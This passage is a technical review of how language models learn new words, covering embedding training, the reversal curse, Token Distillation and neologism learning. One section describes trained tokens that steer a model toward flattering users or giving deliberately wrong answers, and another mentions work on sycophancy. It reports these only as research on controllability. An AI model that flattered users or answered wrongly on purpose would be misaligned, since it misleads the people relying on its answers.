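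| Method | Word is correct | Elsewhere in its sentences | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with the word | −9.21 (1 in 10,000) | −12.75 (1 in 340,000) | −15.13 (1 in 3.7 million) |
| Average of surrounding words | −9.16 (1 in 9,500) | −9.46 (1 in 13,000) | −10.44 (1 in 34,000) |
| Trained vectors | −6.20 (1 in 490) | −9.32 (1 in 11,000) | −10.91 (1 in 55,000) |

Each value is the natural logarithm of a probability, so −6.20 corresponds to $e^{-6.20}$, which is about 0.002, or 1 in 490. Subtracting one logarithm from another gives the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With trained vectors, the word is $e^{10.91 - 6.20}$, or about 110, times as likely where it belongs as in unrelated text. With plain averaging, it is less than 4 times as likely, so averaging gives the model little information about where the word fits.

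Compared with ordinary training, the trained vectors make the word about 20 times as likely in the right place, but also about 70 times as likely in unrelated text ($e^{15.13 - 10.91}$ is 68). The model has learned where the word belongs but overestimates its probability elsewhere, probably because the word appeared too often in the training sentences. Even with replay, at least one sentence in 101 contained it, far more than in normal text. Lampinen and McClelland suggested adding more sentences without the word, or penalising a bias that differs too much from those of other rare words.

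The ordinarily trained model is not a perfect standard either. It gives the word a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the right place, the same as if it divided the probability equally among its whole vocabulary. The figure of 1 in 55,000 is also not very far from how often these words occur in the Treebank. But an average of logarithms gives little weight to the few positions where a word becomes much too likely. By the same reasoning as before, the largest rise in general perplexity with replay, 0.06%, corresponds to an average probability of about 1 in 1,700.

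Better prediction of the new word itself could account for training's whole advantage in perplexity over plain averaging. In the table, the word's log probability in the correct position is 2.96 higher with training than with averaging. In a 20-word sentence, this alone would lower perplexity by 14%. At its best, training cut perplexity by 33%, against roughly 23% for averaging, so perplexity was 13% lower than with averaging.

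With fewer sentences, the results varied widely from word to word. The next table shows each word's probability in the right place divided by its probability in unrelated text, calculated from Lampinen and McClelland's figures.

| Word | After 1 sentence | After 5 sentences | After 10 sentences | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| borrow | 44 | 106 | 97 | 710 |
| cowboys | 4 | 140 | 130 | 1,290 |
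| immune | 1.2 | 9 | 122 | 75 |
| rice | 11 | 47 | 101 | 270 |

After one sentence, the model barely distinguished where "immune" belonged from where it didn't. Plain averaging did better, making the word 4 times as likely in the right place. Averaged over the four words, the ratio after one sentence was about 7. Most of the learning from a single sentence happens in the output embedding, but it may amount to little more than registering that the word exists.

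The vectors trained on their own also differed from those produced by ordinary training. Lampinen and McClelland calculated the dot product of each new output embedding with the output embeddings of all other words, which gives a profile of the words it resembles. Profiles from different runs of ordinary training had an average correlation of 0.93. The profiles of the vectors trained on their own were mostly uncorrelated with these, although after ten sentences they correlated closely with one another (0.97). Different vectors can evidently produce similar predictions, which casts doubt on tests like the one for Nonce2Vec, where a vector counts as good only if it is close to the original.

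### The same method in larger models

These results come from a small recurrent network with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words. Lampinen and McClelland expected their method to work better in a model that understood more, since its frozen weights would contain more knowledge to use. They expected it to fail where that knowledge was missing, such as when a model trained only on English is given a German word.

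Linguists have since used the method in transformers, mostly to study grammar. *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* (2023) reports that after training that changed only the embeddings of new nouns, pretrained models could use those nouns with high overall accuracy across 78 types of sentence structure. In *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024), a model learned the invented verb "pilked" from one sentence with some context. It was then tested on the probability it assigned to other sentences that used the verb in a different construction. Like perplexity, this score combines how well the model predicts the new word with how well it predicts the words after it.

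Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested input use and output use separately. They added two tokens to the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images and text. [wug] stood for one imaginary creature and [wugs] for two. Each was a single token, so the model could not use the "s" to identify the plural. They trained the two vectors on 30 examples, each a picture with a caption such as "Look at the [wug]". The captions were the same for both tokens, so only the pictures showed which was plural.

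To test whether the model could use the tokens as input, the researchers had it choose between a singular and a plural verb after one of them. The smaller version chose correctly 74.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers repeated the training with pictures of a different creature or of pink blobs, it scored 67% to 70%. All of these scores were below the score for real nouns.

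To test whether the model could produce the new word, they gave the smaller version prompts such as "Yesterday I fed one [wug]. Today I fed three hungry", and it continued with [wugs]. In eight of the 16 prompts, the right token was not already in the text, so the model could not copy it. It produced the right token in seven of these and ended the sentence in the other. The examples come from the best of 50 training runs, so they do not give a success rate. They also test the choice between singular and plural, not whether the model can name the creature from a description.

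Both these sizes of Qwen3-VL have tied embeddings, so the same vector represents a token as input and as output. This probably explains why the model could use what it learned from captions when reading the new token. Nothing in the wording after the token depended on number, so the model learned number mainly by predicting the right token for the picture. Sukumaran and colleagues found something similar with sentences in which the article "le" or "la" came before the new noun. Their network could learn the gender only by predicting the noun, yet after one sentence it chose the right adjective 96.5% of the time for masculine nouns and 82.4% for feminine ones. The 2017 network had untied embeddings, so changes to its output embedding could not carry over to the input embedding in this way.

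Newer papers have used this technique as a baseline, with mixed results in teaching models what a word means. In *CoLLEGe*, Teehan, Lake and Ren (2024) trained the vectors in a 7-billion-parameter model on one to four sentences per word, for only one or two steps because more steps made the results worse. The model scored 6.8% at choosing new words to fill a gap, below the 8.1% expected from guessing. Dobler and colleagues used up to 25 text snippets per word in eight models, six of which had separate input and output vectors. The share of correct definitions rose from 18.6% to 59.4%, but the models had already learned these words as sequences of smaller tokens.

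## Fine-tuning the whole model on a few sentences: from name to description and back

Fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, not only the new word's vectors. A cheaper version called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps an existing weight matrix *W* frozen and trains a correction to it, the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the correction takes 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Both versions use the same loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each token from the tokens before it.

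### What a definition trains

For the sentence "A dax is a small red fruit", counting each word as one token and leaving out the first, the loss is

$$\begin{aligned} L = &-\ln p(\text{dax} \mid \text{A}) \\ &-\ln p(\text{is} \mid \text{A dax}) \\ &-\ln p(\text{a} \mid \text{A dax is}) \\ &-\ln p(\text{small} \mid \text{A dax is a}) \\ &-\ln p(\text{red} \mid \text{A dax is a small}) \\ &-\ln p(\text{fruit} \mid \text{A dax is a small red}) \end{aligned}$$

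Only the first term trains the model to produce "dax", and only after "A", which could come before thousands of other nouns. The other five terms train the model to predict what follows "dax", so they teach input use. No term contains the probability of "dax" after "a small red fruit is called a". A change in the shared weights might raise that probability, but the loss does not reward it.

If the sentence is "A small red fruit is called a dax", the last term in the loss is −ln *p*(dax | A small red fruit is called a). This trains output use, but no term trains the model to predict the description from the name. Newspaper sentences like those in the 2017 experiment often have the new word in the middle, so they train both to some extent. A dictionary-style definition starts with the word, so it is poor training for output use.

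### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the order matters. The researchers had GPT-4 invent people with distinctive descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In one set of 30 facts the name always came before the description, and in another it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. A third set gave 30 other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on all three sets, then tested them with new wordings. The table shows how often the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, answered correctly.

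| Order in training | Asked for the description | Asked for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

When training put the name before the description, the model learned to give the description from the name but not the name from the description. Training in the other order had the opposite result. The 50% accuracy on descriptions is low partly because answers had to match exactly, which is harder for a description than for a name. Poorly trained output embeddings cannot explain the 0% accuracy on names, because the names consist of familiar tokens and the same model produced nearly all the names it had learned in the other order.

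Training on sentences that put the name before the description did not make the correct name more likely than a random one when the model was given the description. In one run of the largest model, the correct name had an average log probability of −10.47 (about 1 in 35,000), and a random name had −10.28 (about 1 in 29,000). None of the 12 runs, across four model sizes, showed a significant difference. Enlarging the training set to 40,000 documents did not help a small GPT-3, and updating every weight of Llama-7b did not help either.

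When Berglund and colleagues put the fact in the prompt instead, GPT-3 models of all sizes reversed it at least 96% of the time. This test is easier because the model can copy the answer from the prompt.

Each of these descriptions fits only one person, but many things can fit the definition of a common noun. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". If a dax is defined as a small red fruit, a model asked to name a small red fruit could correctly answer "a cherry" instead of "a dax". This is another reason to test output use by having the model choose between new words.

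### Why the reverse does not follow

Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step adds information about the description to the representation of the name because this helps to predict the description, while adding the name to the representation of the description would have no similar benefit. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise attributes the failure to left-to-right order, after a controlled study ruled out poor understanding of inverse relations as the cause.

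In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for a simplified one-layer transformer. After training in one direction, the model gives all candidate names the same logit when asked the reverse question. They also proved that adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" fixes the problem in this model, even though these sentences contain no information about who is married to whom.

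A matrix with one word and one description gives the idea. The rows stand for what the model reads and the columns for what it predicts, with "dax" first and "fruit" second:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ x & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The definition requires only the 1 in the top right of the first matrix. Sentences that map each item to itself add the two diagonal 1s in the second matrix. There, *x* is the strength of the untrained link from "fruit" to "dax". Gradient descent in this model favours a small nuclear norm, which is lower for matrices with a simpler structure. The norm is about 2.24 if *x* is 0 and 2 if *x* is 1, so the simplest solution includes the reverse link. In practice, adding these sentences raised the score of a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters on reversed questions from near zero to about 50%.

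### Failures in the trained order

A fine-tuned model can also fail when the prompt keeps the trained order but changes the wording. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught a 410-million-parameter model the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model produced the right capital 99.5% of the time when given "The capital of X is", but never when given the list entry "- Capital of X:", even after four times as much training.

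A second model was first trained on other countries, with their capitals given in five different forms. It was then trained on the new facts in the same way as the first model, and it answered 97.7% of the list entries correctly. The list form was new to both models. The difference also appeared with LoRA, and this result is the only direct evidence here on that method.

The first model had stored the facts, but its internal state after a list entry did not retrieve them. When the researchers replaced that state with the one that follows "The capital of X is", accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. A test of a new word can therefore underestimate what the model has learned if the question looks different from the training sentence. Berglund and colleagues reduced this risk by training on many paraphrases.

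### Nonsense words in the weights and in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a text for 200 to 1,000 steps with putting the same text in the prompt. They scored answers by which of several options the model assigned the highest probability, without showing it the options.

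With the invented celebrities, the model had to choose between four names. After fine-tuning on name-first sentences, its accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The model always chose names it had seen after a description in training, whichever person the question described. When the text was in the prompt, it was almost always right.

A second dataset used nonsense words in 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples with different opening phrases. Putting the comparisons in the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning here. Nonsense words may make a long prompt harder to use, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered the prompted model's accuracy considerably. The test asked whether glon are "less" or "more" dangerous than femp, so it measured whether the model could understand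 the new words in reverse order, but never required it to choose one as the answer.

The third dataset resembles vocabulary learning more closely. The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, so "Dogs are a type of mammal" became "gruds are a type of abmes". The facts filled 2,200 short articles. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals such as "abmes include gruds", perhaps because it could infer the answer from other facts in the articles. The prompted model did better than the fine-tuned one.

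For some categories, the articles gave only the parent category, which is much like learning a word from one short definition. The model had to infer everything else, for example that gruds are warm-blooded because they are a kind of abme and abmes are warm-blooded. This remained difficult, and putting the text in the prompt helped very little. On some tests, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the text in the prompt than with fine-tuning, so the advantage of using the prompt also depends on the model.

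### Training the missing direction

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to draw inferences from text in its prompt to improve fine-tuning. They had a language model write out what follows from each sentence, and added the results to the training text. From "trillips are taller than zax", for example, the model can infer "zax are shorter than trillips". In a second version, the model received the whole dataset and combined facts from different articles. With these additions, the fine-tuned model came close to the prompted one on the celebrities and did better than it in many of the other tests. For a dax, the added sentence might be "The small red fruit is called a dax", and training on it would add the missing loss term.

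The additions worked better as separate training examples than together in one document. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model learns little from a restatement that the preceding text already makes easy to predict. A model may therefore get less practice producing a new word from one paragraph that uses it three times than from three separate sentences that each use it once.

Reversing the text mechanically doesn't require another model to draw inferences. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards. Backwards, the dax sentence becomes "fruit red small a is dax A", so the model has to predict "dax" after reading its description. They tested this on invented celebrities with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

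| Training text | Name, after name-first training | Description, after description-first training |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Original and reversed, with names kept intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Original and reversed in random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Accuracy in the trained order hardly changed. But the reversal has to preserve the order within each name or description. Reversing individual tokens or words improved the scores by only 2 or 3 points, because it reversed that order too. Reversing words would leave a single word like "dax" intact, but reversing tokens would not if the tokeniser splits it.

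Another approach is to hide words and train the model to restore them. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this on the nonsense comparisons by requiring the model to produce the missing nonsense word. Accuracy stayed near 0% with ordinary next-word training. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 60.2%. Gemma 3, a left-to-right model with 4 billion parameters, reached 16.7% when each training sentence followed a copy of itself with words hidden. Both models had also been trained on other facts in both orders.

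Both fell to 0% when the researchers never hid the word that the reversed question asked for. The models therefore needed practice predicting that word from the rest of the sentence. Even with this practice, they seemed to store the two directions as separate facts, since their internal states for a statement and its reverse remained far apart. Diffusion language models, which generate text by filling gaps, have a weaker asymmetry for the same reason, but *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that recent analyses still find reversal failures.

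### The gap in newer models

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, repeated the celebrity experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also trained the model to output the names at random, without descriptions, so that each name had some chance of appearing. After ordinary fine-tuning, it still failed to name people from their descriptions, even with 16 attempts per question.

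The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in writing before it answered, which helped. Asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, it listed names one at a time, recalled each person's description, and moved on if the description did not fit. This replaces the reverse question with a series of questions in the trained order, from name to description. It fails if the model never lists the right name or recalls a description incorrectly, and accuracy remained well below that of a model with the facts in its prompt. However, the skill of reasoning about stored facts carried over to a separate dataset on which the model had not practised it, unlike the benefit of adding inferred sentences, which have to be added for each new fact.

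Facts from ordinary training show a smaller gap, probably because many of them appear in both orders in the text. In a 2023 test on 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, counting only facts that a model could complete in their original context. Without reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original order and 74% in reverse. Reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2.

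In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models. The models could recognise the answer but often failed to produce it. A multiple-choice test of a new word could therefore miss a model's difficulty in producing it. These models are no longer the newest, and the test did not control how often each fact appeared in each order, so the fine-tuning experiments are better evidence about a word that a model has seen in only a few sentences.

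### New knowledge in unrelated answers

Fine-tuning can also make a word too common. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one text at a time. Each contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". After a model had learned a text that associated joy with vermilion, it also used the word for human skin, sand and polluted water. The researchers call this priming and measure it as

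$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over prompts } c \text{ of } \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid c)}{p_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid c)}$$

The prompts *c*, such as "The color of sand typically is", are unrelated to the text but are completed by the same kind of word. If the probability of "vermilion" after such a prompt rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 100.

The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in its text before training. Texts caused priming when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and very little when it was above. Three presentations of a text, spaced 20 training steps apart, were enough to show this pattern. The pattern was much weaker when the text was only in the prompt. One possible explanation is that learning an improbable word takes a larger change to the weights. This fitted only PaLM 2, where learning the text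 and priming rose together, which they did not in Llama or Gemma.

All 12 keywords were existing words, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about new ones. A nonce word is almost always improbable before training, which suggests a high risk of priming. Gemini's preference for the celebrity names regardless of the question also suggests this risk, as does the overuse of new words in the 2017 experiment, which replay reduced.

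Sun and colleagues tested two ways to reduce priming. The first is to rewrite the text so that intermediate steps lead up to the keyword and make it less surprising. On the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. Rewriting may work less well for a nonce word, because no description can make the spelling "dax" predictable.

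The second remedy discards the largest 8% of the changes to the weights. In PaLM 2, it cut priming by a median of 96%. The model still learned the text, and it predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. The researchers could not explain why the remedy works. It might suit new words better because it does not depend on the keyword's meaning, but they did not test it on them.

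## New tokens that a model reads but does not produce: Token Distillation and neologism learning

Fine-tuning changes weights that all words share, so learning one word can disturb many others. Token Distillation and neologism learning, both from 2025, avoid this by freezing the model and training only a new token's input embedding. In the 2017 experiment, training the input embedding alone had little effect on prediction. The newer methods use more informative training, after which the embedding gives the model a great deal of information, but neither method teaches the model to produce the token.

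### Replacing several pieces with one token

Token Distillation is for words that a model has already learned as a sequence of several tokens. Giving such a word its own token shortens the input, so processing it takes less compute. Dobler and colleagues look for a single input embedding that affects how the model processes the rest of the text in the same way the original tokens did.

The training runs each example through the frozen model twice. In "a palatable soup with bread", for instance, the first run spells "palatable" as "pal", "at" and "able", and the second uses the new token. The internal states at "soup", "with" and "bread" differ between the runs, and training adjusts the new embedding *e* to reduce the difference:

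$$\min_{e} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{|M_s|} \sum_{(i,j) \in M_s} \lVert H_e(s)_i - H(s)_j \rVert^2$$

Here *S* is the set of examples, $H(s)_j$ is the last layer's internal state at position *j* in the run with the pieces, and $H_e(s)_i$ is the state at the same word in the run with the new token. $M_s$ is the set of matching positions after the new token. If the state at "soup" is (1, 2) with the pieces and (1, 1.5) with the new token, the squared distance for that pair is 0.25.

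Next-word training adjusts the new token's embedding using only the word that came next, which the other words in the sentence often make easy to predict without it. Token Distillation trains the embedding against a target of thousands of numbers at every later position, which may be why it learns more from the same examples.

Each word gets at most 25 snippets of text, each cut to 50 tokens. Training 2,500 new tokens takes less than ten minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers added tokens for frequent biomedical terms to eight models and took the snippets from medical abstracts. They then tested the models on medical benchmarks and asked them to define the new tokens, and a larger model judged the definitions.

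| Input embedding of the new token | Average on medical benchmarks | Correct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| None (original spelling in pieces) | 66.5 | 95.8% |
| Random | 57.5 | 0.1% |
| Mean of the pieces | 60.8 | 18.6% |
| Next-word training | 63.0 | 59.4% |
| Token Distillation | 64.6 | 74.4% |
| Token Distillation with some next-word training | 64.7 | 83.3% |

Both tests measure how well a model reads the new token, because the token is always in the question. Using random embeddings for the new tokens lowers benchmark scores by 9 points, and Token Distillation recovers about four fifths of that loss. In a similar test with French words in four models, Token Distillation averaged 72.9, compared with 73.2 for the original spelling and 70.8 for next-word training.

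These new tokens stand for words the model already knows, and the snippets only give it occasions to use that knowledge. When the models wrote the snippets themselves, the benchmark average fell only from 64.6 to 64.3. Dobler and colleagues also tried comparing states after an early layer, such as the fourth, in two models and got good results in both. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that models assemble words from their pieces in the early layers.

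The method has little to copy when a word is new to the model. Dobler and colleagues say that it generally does not apply if the original model cannot process the word meaningfully. With "dax", it would produce an embedding that imitates a word the model does not know. One could define "dax" in the prompt for the first run and omit the definition from the second, so that the embedding has to supply the missing information, but that would be a different experiment, because their two runs always contain the same text.

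Even for known words, the choice of snippets matters. "Tender" usually means soft or gentle, but in finance it is a type of offer, so an embedding trained on financial text will lean towards the financial meaning. The method also works less well for short pieces such as "ed" and "fer", which occur in many unrelated words.

### Why the method cannot teach an output embedding

Changing the new token's output embedding does not affect the loss, because the loss compares internal states that the model computes before it uses the output embeddings. Comparing the two runs' predictions instead would not help, because the original model does not have the new token and so provides no target probability for it. When the researchers tried comparing predictions, they had to leave the new token out.

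The original model gives the spelled-out word a probability, and a different loss could perhaps use that probability as a target for the output embedding. Dobler and colleagues instead suggest training the output embedding by ordinary next-word prediction, or not using one.

A new token can go without an output embedding only if the model keeps its input and output embeddings separate. Two of the eight models, the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, use the same vector for both. In one of them, Token Distillation made a new token's vector extremely long. A longer vector can give a much larger logit, and the model produced that token all the time. None of that model's definitions were correct, which accounts for much of the shortfall in the table, since the other seven models averaged 85%.

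Adding next-word training, scaled down so that it did not dominate, raised this model's score to 79.5%. Next-word training penalises a token that takes probability from the correct word, which limits the length of the vector. The other tied model did not have this problem, so tying can cause it but does not always do so.

### Projecting an internal state into both tables

Kaplan and colleagues obtain an output embedding as well. Their method uses the single vector that a model forms internally for a word with several pieces, and converts it into the two vectors the word would need as a token. They tested it on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

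1. The model reads the word in pieces. The researchers take the vector at the last piece from the earliest layer where it is enough for the model to repeat the whole word. If no layer passes this test, they do not add the word.
2. Two linear maps convert this vector into a provisional input embedding ê and a provisional output embedding û. The researchers fit the maps on existing tokens, whose internal vectors and embeddings they can compare directly.
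3. A short training run on ordinary text adjusts the provisional vectors with two matrices, $W_E$ and $W_U$:

$$e = \hat{e} + W_E\,\hat{e}, \qquad u = \hat{u} + W_U\,\hat{u}$$

All the new tokens share these two matrices, and the rest of the model stays frozen. Training took up to 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

The researchers tested whether the model could produce the new tokens by looking at positions in unseen text where one of them was the correct next token. They counted how often the model ranked that token first.

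| Text | New token ranked first, starting from the mean of its pieces | New token ranked first, starting from the projected vectors | First piece ranked first by the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 7.1% | 17.1% | 32.2% |
| Medical abstracts | 12.3% | 18.0% | 28.0% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 11.7% | 40.2% | 41.3% |

The last column is only a rough standard, since predicting the first piece is easier than predicting the whole word. In English, the expanded model often started the word with its old first piece instead of the new token. When either counted as correct, the model scored 28.4% on Wikipedia and 25.9% on the medical abstracts. In Arabic, it almost always used the new token when it predicted the word.

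With the projected vectors, adding the new tokens lowered accuracy on all words by at most 0.6 percentage points. When the new tokens instead started from the mean of their pieces, accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points on the English texts and from 53.5% to 21.1% on the Arabic one.

A mostly frozen model can therefore produce new tokens in suitable places, at least for words it already knew. But when Dobler and colleagues tried the method, its first step succeeded for only 60–90% of their biomedical words and 25–50% of their French ones. On the medical benchmarks, the method averaged 62.5, below Token Distillation's 64.6, even though keeping the original spelling of the words it left out helped its score.

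### A new word for a way of answering

Neologism learning also trains one input embedding in a frozen model, but the token may represent something the model has no single word for. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* proposed the method in February 2025, arguing that people and models have different concepts and need new words to communicate them.

One of its first examples was a token for varied answers. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, an early Gemma model nearly always chose 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of having found a randomly chosen number, whereas random guessing has a 69% chance after ten. The guesses varied much more when the prompt included the trained token.

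In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They trained a separate token for each of seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or answering in a single sentence. Each training prompt was a question followed by "Give me a [token] answer," paired with a chosen answer that showed the behaviour and a rejected answer in the model's usual style. A stronger model wrote the chosen answers.

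Each token had 2,100 such examples, three for each of 700 questions, so this is not few-shot learning. Token Distillation uses at most 25 examples, and they are shorter.

The loss has two parts, both measured relative to the original model. The first falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable compared with the rejected one, and the second falls as the chosen answer itself becomes more probable. Without the second part, training could reduce the first by making both answers less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability fell more. Ordinary next-word training on the chosen answers alone scored 70% on average, compared with 92% for this loss.

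These scores measure how far the token moves the model from its usual behaviour towards that of the training answers:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the token} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of the training answers} - \text{usual score}}$$

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence token averaged 1.2. With the token, Gemma's answers averaged about two sentences, which closed 98% of the gap. A score above 100% means the model went further than the training answers.

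| Behaviour | Trained token | Description in its place | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

All of these results concern how the model reads the new tokens as input. The researchers left the tokens out of the output vocabulary, so the model could not generate them, and no training answer contained one.

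The tokens' effect also depended somewhat on the wording of the request. On five of the behaviours, they closed 101% of the gap with the training phrase but only 75% on average with phrases such as "Answer in a [token] manner". Training with 16 different phrases, six of them negated, raised that average to 96%. For prompts that combined two tokens, the score rose from 52% to 76%. Jang and colleagues found a similar dependence on wording when they fine-tuned a model on the capitals of invented countries.

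### The model's descriptions of its new words

Hewitt and colleagues also prompted Gemma to explain what the tokens meant, which they call self-verbalization. Gemma described responses for the wrong-answer token as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". The training examples had only shown what kind of answer followed the token, without describing it, but Gemma could still put some of what it had learned into words.

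The researchers checked the descriptions by substituting them for the tokens in the prompt, which closed 83% of the gap on average. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had produced each description by condensing Gemma's answers to 12 questions about the token into one instruction. For comparison, Gemini also read answers to nearly the same questions without the token.

Gemini could therefore use the style of the answers as well as their content. If Gemma flattered the user while describing the flattery token, Gemini could have relied on the flattery itself. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the token for "like". The 83% reflects both Gemma's descriptions of the tokens and its behavior when they were in the prompt.

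The best single-word synonym that Gemma generated for each token closed only 39% of the gap on average. Some synonyms made little sense to people. For one token for single-sentence answers, Gemma generated "lack" and falsely described the token as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Asking for "a lack answer" still cut Gemma's responses from 42.9 to 15.8 sentences, and it cut the median response from Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4.

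A model that describes a token is still using it as input, because the token is in the question. A test of output use would show the model a flattering answer and ask for the word that describes it. The model could not give that word, because the token is missing from its output vocabulary. The training also always put the token before the behaviour. In the fine-tuning experiments, models trained on names before descriptions could not produce the name from the description, so allowing the model to generate the token would probably not be enough.

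### Prompts and LoRA as alternatives

Hewitt and colleagues compared training new tokens with putting ten examples of a behaviour in the prompt. On five of the behaviours, the prompt examples closed 46% of the gap in Gemma, and the trained tokens closed 101%. But each token was trained on 2,100 examples, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method teaches the model more per example.

Stronger models needed no training for this. With the same ten examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96% of the gap and Gemini 2.5 Pro closed 86%. Much of a trained token's advantage may therefore come from the small model's weakness.

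Training helped more with giving answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer, a behaviour that is hard to see in examples. The trained token succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. For short answers, the examples in the prompt did better, succeeding 92% of the time compared with 74% for the trained token.

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared neologism learning with LoRA, which trains a small correction to the model's weights. They taught the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to give short answers and answers suitable for children, using 1,030 examples for each. Each new token had 4,096 trainable numbers, while the LoRA correction had 3.4 million.

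| Method | Gap closed, short answers | Gap closed, answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| New token | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| LoRA | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Plain English instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |

The LoRA model got a negative score because it sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Its median answer was 75.5 words long, which closed 86.9% of the gap. Park and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods and did not tune them for LoRA, so the result does not show that a new token is generally better. A practical advantage of the token is that users can leave it out to get the model's normal behaviour.

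A plain instruction worked as well as the new token for short answers and better for children's answers. When a few ordinary words can describe the behaviour, a trained token mainly shortens the prompt.

Park and colleagues did not prevent the model from generating the new token. When they asked about the token for children's answers, the model occasionally produced invented words such as "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand. They suspect that these were failed attempts at the new word, which the model could not produce because no training answer contained it. They did not test this explanation, but it fits a token whose output side has had no useful training.

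A token that changes a model's behaviour does not necessarily help the model recognise that behaviour. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained tokens for undesirable behaviours such as sycophancy, then tested whether the model could both recognise the behaviour in a text and compare two texts consistently. After training only on "Give me a [token] answer" requests, the model could do both in 1 of 12 cases. After training on direct questions about the behaviour, some of which had the token as their answer, it could do both in 17 of 18 runs.

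### How many examples are enough in theory

Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, calculated how many examples are enough to learn a new token in a simplified model of language. In this model, the next token depends only on the current one, so a table can describe the whole model. Each token's row lists the probabilities of the tokens that can follow it.

In the simplest case, the new token behaves exactly like one existing token, as a perfect synonym would. Learning it means finding the existing token whose row matches. The procedure counts which tokens follow the new one in the examples, turns the counts into proportions *p*, and picks the row *q* with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence:

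$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

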